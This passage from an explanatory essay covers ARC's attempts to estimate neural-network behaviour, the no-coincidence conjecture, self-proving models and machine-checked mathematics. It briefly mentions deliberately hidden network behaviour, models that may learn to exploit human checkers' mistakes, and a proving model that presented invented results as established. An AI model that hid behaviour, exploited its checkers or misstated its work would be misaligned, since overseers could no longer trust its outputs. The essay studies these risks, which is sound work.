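| 10 | 2 | Over 99.99% | Fully understood, and far cheaper to estimate than to sample |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less understood, and about as cheap to estimate as to sample |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Partly understood, with no adequate estimate |

In the network with 432 parameters, ARC identified what five of the 16 neurons do. One approximately stores the largest number seen before the latest one, and others work out what the largest number would be if one of the numbers were missing. ARC used this idea to design a network by hand that is 99% accurate, but the idea didn't fully explain how the trained network works. Most of the remaining 11 neurons have too many connections to separate in this way, and ARC couldn't use what it knew to estimate the trained network's accuracy well.

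ARC challenged readers to estimate this network's accuracy as efficiently as sampling does, and said that doing so for most of the larger networks would be a major breakthrough. Two readers have since posted partial explanations. One found a formula, based on the two largest numbers so far and how long ago the largest appeared, that accounts for about 99% of the variation in the signals from four neurons. The other described how the activations encode positions as points along a spiral. Neither account included an estimate of the network's accuracy.

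The largest network that ARC more or less understands is therefore less than four times the size of the lender's nine-parameter network, while language models have billions of parameters. Larger networks may still be explainable, since few people have tried to explain small ones this completely.

### What an estimate can miss

The reliability of an estimate depends on how thoroughly the person making it has searched for structure. In the three-neuron example, the figure of one in a billion depended on the neurons being independent. If all three respond to the same thing, they are always active together, and the harm occurs on one input in 1,000. The estimate would be wrong by a factor of a million, and the person who made it would have no warning.

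Someone could also hide structure on purpose. Cryptography gives strong reasons to think that people can build computations whose hidden behaviour nobody else could find in a practical amount of time. ARC proposes building the explanation during training, so that it records any hidden behaviour as training creates it. This might protect a developer who controls training, but not a customer who receives a finished network.

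The results for random networks also describe average errors over many possible sets of weights, so they don't guarantee a limit on the error for any one network, as a proof would. This is a significant loss for a claim such as "this model will almost never cause serious harm", although a proof would help only if someone could produce it.

The explanation also doesn't have to be readable. It might consist of millions of cumulants, or of advice that only a program can use. ARC accepts this, and describes its approach as ambitious and mechanistic but perhaps not as interpretability. If the approach succeeded, developers could learn how likely a network is to fail without being able to understand why, and Omar would be no closer to knowing why the lender refused him.

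### The no-coincidence conjecture

ARC's approach can work only if surprising behaviour always has an explanation. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has described a similar "no-coincidence principle" in mathematics, which holds that an outrageous coincidence must have a reason. ARC has turned this principle into a precise conjecture about circuits.

Suppose a circuit turns 30 bits into 30 bits and is reversible, meaning that each output comes from exactly one input. About a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit scrambles its inputs thoroughly, about one in 1,024 of these will also produce an output ending in ten zeros, or about 1,000 in all. It would be an astonishing coincidence if there were none.

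The conjecture is that every circuit with this property, whatever its size, has a fairly short explanation that a single fast program can check. The program must reject every proposed explanation for at least 99% of random circuits, which prevents it from accepting everything. It may be wrong about the remaining 1%, so an explanation it accepts doesn't have to be a proof.

If the conjecture is true, explanations of this kind could apply in many more cases than proofs can, but it guarantees only that an explanation exists, not that anyone can find or understand it. If the conjecture is false, some circuits behave in remarkable ways for no reason that anyone could state briefly, and some neural networks might too.

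In *Returning to ARC* (2026), ARC's executive director, Paul Christiano, considers it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations, but less than 50% likely that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour itself. His main reason for hope is that mathematicians have discovered thousands of surprising facts by hand and then explained them by hand, so gradient descent might be able to explain what it has produced. The comparison is encouraging but weak, because mathematicians can choose problems that seem within reach, while a developer has to explain whatever network training produces. Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within six to twelve months.

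## Checking the answer instead of the network

For some tasks, people can check a network's answer without examining the network. Suppose a network has to sort a list of numbers from smallest to largest. A short program can confirm that each number in the output is at least as large as the one before it, and that every number appears as often in the output as in the input. If the input is 3, 1, 3, the output 1, 3, 3 passes, but 1, 2, 3 fails because it has a 2 in place of one of the 3s.

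An output that passes is the correct answer for this list, however it was produced. The user only has to trust the checking program and the computer that runs it. But the check proves nothing about the network's output on other lists. A network that returned 1, 3, 3 for every input would pass on this list and fail on almost every other. The user therefore has to check every answer, and has no answer to use when a check fails.

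Checking also has to be easier than the task, or the checker could do the task itself. Sorting a million numbers takes roughly 20 comparisons per number, while confirming that they are in order takes only about one per number.

### Answers that come with a certificate

For harder tasks, the network can supply a certificate with its answer. The certificates in earlier sections supported claims about a network over a range of inputs, but these support a single answer. Suppose a network answers that the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30, the largest number that divides both, is 6. A checker can quickly confirm that 6 divides both, but a larger number might too. The network can rule this out by adding two more numbers, −1 and 3, because

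−1 × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6.

Any number that divides both 84 and 30 also divides the left-hand side, so it divides 6 and can't be larger than 6. A wrong answer can't have a certificate of this kind.

Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, call a network self-proving if it usually gives correct answers and proves them to a fixed checker. People write the checker by hand, and it must have two properties:

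- **Completeness:** some honest prover can always get the checker to accept the correct answer.
- **Soundness:** whatever the prover does, the checker accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s, a small number.

Both properties hold for every input, but the network only has to do well on average. It is β-self-proving if the checker accepts its answers with probability at least β on inputs drawn from a stated population. In that case, at least a fraction β − s of its answers are correct.

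Soundness allows for a small chance of error because some checkers ask random questions. Suppose a woman who can't tell red from green holds two otherwise identical balls, and a friend claims that they differ in colour. She hides them, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether they have changed places. If the balls are the same colour, the friend can only guess, and has less than one chance in a million of being right 20 times in a row. If the friend is right all 20 times, she can be almost certain that the colours differ, even though she still can't see the difference.

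In principle, exchanges like this can settle a very wide range of precisely stated questions, though an honest prover may need an impractical amount of computing. Amit and colleagues tried a much easier case, training transformers with 6.3 million parameters to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000 and prove that their answers were correct.

| Training data | Correct answers | Answers proved to the checker |
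|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | None |
| Answers with accepted proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, followed by reinforcement learning from the checker's verdicts | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Answers with accepted proofs and intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

With the last network, the checker rejects about four answers in 100. Between one and two of those are wrong, and the rest are correct but unproved. The first network makes fewer mistakes, but its user can't tell which answers are wrong.

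Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*, apply the idea to decisions under published rules, using a method they call proof-carrying output. A named authority publishes a rule φ that a computer can always evaluate, and an answer y to a signed input x complies if φ(x, y) = 1. The AI system must return a machine-checkable proof of compliance with its answer. For example, if the rule sets tax at 20% of income above $10,000, the system might return a tax of $4,000 on an income of $30,000, with a proof that the rule gives this figure.

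Before acting on the answer, the user records a sealed commitment on a ledger whose entries nobody can change. The commitment covers the question, the rule, the answer, the proof, the time and the version of the checker, so an auditor can later establish what the checker approved. Avni and colleagues built working versions for tax calculations, rule compliance in self-driving cars, and transparency in recommendations.

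They exclude free-form prose from the method, and also whether the inputs are authentic and whether the rule is right. For example, if a clerk had mistyped Omar's debt, a proof that his refusal followed from the lender's rules would still be valid, but it would be based on the wrong figure.

### Machine-checked mathematics

Mathematicians already use this arrangement on unsolved problems. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system that writes proofs for the proof assistant Lean. A mathematician states a theorem in Lean and puts the word "sorry" where the proof should go. A language model tries to replace "sorry" with proof steps, Lean reports any errors, and the model tries again. The system succeeds only if Lean accepts a proof with no "sorry" left and another program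 confirms that the model hasn't improperly changed the theorem.

AlphaProof Nexus solved 9 of 353 open problems from a catalogue of questions posed by Paul Erdős and his collaborators, including two that had been open for 56 years. The computing cost a few hundred dollars per solved problem, not counting the search for problems the system could solve. The system also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences. It failed on 97% of the Erdős problems, so few people would trust it on its record, but those failures don't make the nine proofs that Lean accepted any less reliable.

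The checker catches flaws that a tired referee might miss in a written argument. In its failed attempts, the model often left the whole difficulty of a problem in one unproved step that restated the theorem in slightly different words. It also relied on invented results, which it described as established and left unproved.

OpenAI has published results with and without such checks. In August 2026 it released solutions to ten long-standing problems, and Quartz (2026) reported that the Lean proofs of all ten contained no "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The model had worked on roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

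Only some of the October results have Lean proofs. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports a share of about 42% of the main results, citing OpenAI's repository. Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) reports 162 of the 722 manuscripts, or 22%. The percentages differ in what they count, main results in the first and manuscripts in the second, since a family can contain several manuscripts.

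Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of the three and a construction used in the other two. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or repairable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the results that have no Lean proof. He has also asked OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve. Publishing them wouldn't affect the proofs Lean has accepted, but it would help readers judge the other proofs, for which they have to rely partly on the model's record.

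Independent researchers have examined only part of the release. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts close to his field and found seven relevant and only one formally checked, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, compiled 96 projects from OpenAI's Lean library. Compiling a project reruns Lean's checks, which gives some independent support for the logic of those proofs. However, Aryal set out to measure the proofs' structure, not to test whether the theorems match OpenAI's claims about them.

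### A valid proof of the wrong statement

Lean checks a proof against the statement in the file, so a person still has to judge whether that statement is the intended one. The problem of specification arises again, even in mathematics.

In one of the Erdős problems, set A contains the numbers whose base-3 form uses only the digits 0 and 1, and set B is the same for base 4. The problem asks whether the sums of a number from A and a number from B have positive density, which roughly means that they make up more than a negligible share of all whole numbers. But "density" has several definitions. Natural density is the value that the share of whole numbers up to N settles on as N grows, if it settles. A ninth of the numbers from 1 to 99 begin with the digit 1, but more than half of those from 1 to 199 do, and the share keeps swinging like this forever. The numbers that begin with 1 therefore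 have no natural density, so it is true but beside the point that they don't have a positive one. Lower density avoids this problem by using the lowest level the share keeps returning to, which for these numbers is a ninth.

The Lean version of the Erdős problem originally used natural density, and AlphaProof Nexus found a proof for it. People then changed the statement to lower density, and the system proved that the lower density is zero. It also solved a problem from a list by the mathematician Ben Green for real-valued functions. Green then explained that he had meant complex-valued functions, and that version took further work by both the researchers and the system.

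Some precautions help catch faulty translations. A language model had translated the conjectures about number sequences into Lean, so AlphaProof Nexus first had to prove that each formal definition produced the first few known terms of its sequence. This check would miss a mistake that affects only later terms. People also reviewed the statements by hand. For *FormalProofBench* (2026), a collection of 200 problems for testing AI systems, at least one person other than the translator reviewed each translation, because faulty statements are common in such collections.

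A theorem's statement is usually far easier to check than its proof. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), a lecture on mathematics and AI, mentions news that Claude had finished a project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days, writing about 14 million lines of Lean. Reading them at one line per second, day and night, would take more than five months. The theorem itself fits on one line: no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. But the project began by assuming the mathematics known by about the 1980s, so a careful reader would also want to know which results the finished proof still assumes.

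### Whether such proofs can be readable

Lean accepts any correct proof, however confusing, so a system that only has to satisfy Lean doesn't have to write clearly. Aryal's measurements suggest that this affects OpenAI's proofs. Without their intermediate claims, 40% of these proofs would have been shorter, compared with 13% of those in mathlib, Lean's main library. Proving a repeated step once and reusing the result can also shorten a proof. OpenAI's proofs achieved 31% of the shortening possible this way, while mathlib's achieved 73%. Among proofs that call no automated tools, the figures were 55% and 86%. A short proof isn't always clear, though, and mathlib is a demanding comparison because its contributors write it for others to reuse.

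Mathematicians had mixed reactions to the accompanying manuscripts. According to Infobae, Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI garbage, and Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague couldn't understand the one about one of his favourite problems. But formal proofs can help people understand a problem. Mathematicians who worked with AlphaProof Nexus said that even its failed attempts helped them do this, because Lean had already checked the finished parts and they could concentrate on the gaps.

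Researchers have also trained models to write solutions that others can follow. In a prover-verifier game, one network learns to produce convincing solutions and another learns to judge them. If a weaker network can follow a solution, a person might find it easier to follow too. Kirchner and colleagues used such games in 2024 to obtain solutions that people could read, and Amit and colleagues describe the effort as successful. But a judge that has learned its task from examples can make mistakes, so its approval doesn't prove that a solution is correct.

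*Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024), by Hammond and Adam-Day, studied games with more than one prover, and games in which the judge learns only that a claim is true, which is almost the opposite of an explanation. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) treats a person as the checker and allows for the person's mistakes. It also asks whether a guarantee limits false acceptances whatever the prover does, or only on average. The difference matters because a model trained to convince people might learn to exploit the mistakes they tend to make.

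### Decisions without a certificate

A checker needs a precise rule for what counts as a right answer, and all the facts that the rule depends on. Medical judgements usually lack at least one of these. A program could certify that a dose of chemotherapy is below the published limit for a patient's weight, but not that the patient needs chemotherapy. Open-ended advice, such as whether to change careers, has no agreed rule. For actions in the world, some of the facts are often missing. A program might prove that a robot's planned path avoids every obstacle on its map, but the map may not show someone who has just walked into the room.

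Where certificates exist, they show that trust in a decision doesn't require an explanation of it. Someone who checks that 6 is the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30 has grounds for trust in that particular answer, not just in the network's average accuracy, without knowing how the network found it. The certificate's numbers, −1 and 3, help explain why 6 is correct, but they don't explain why the network answered 6. And 14 million lines of Lean can justify believing a theorem without explaining it to anyone.

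The counterexample doesn't cover most of the decisions people want explained, because no program can check whether a diagnosis is right or whether a prisoner will commit another crime. A certificate could show that the lender followed its published rules when it refused Omar a loan, but not that he would have failed to repay it.
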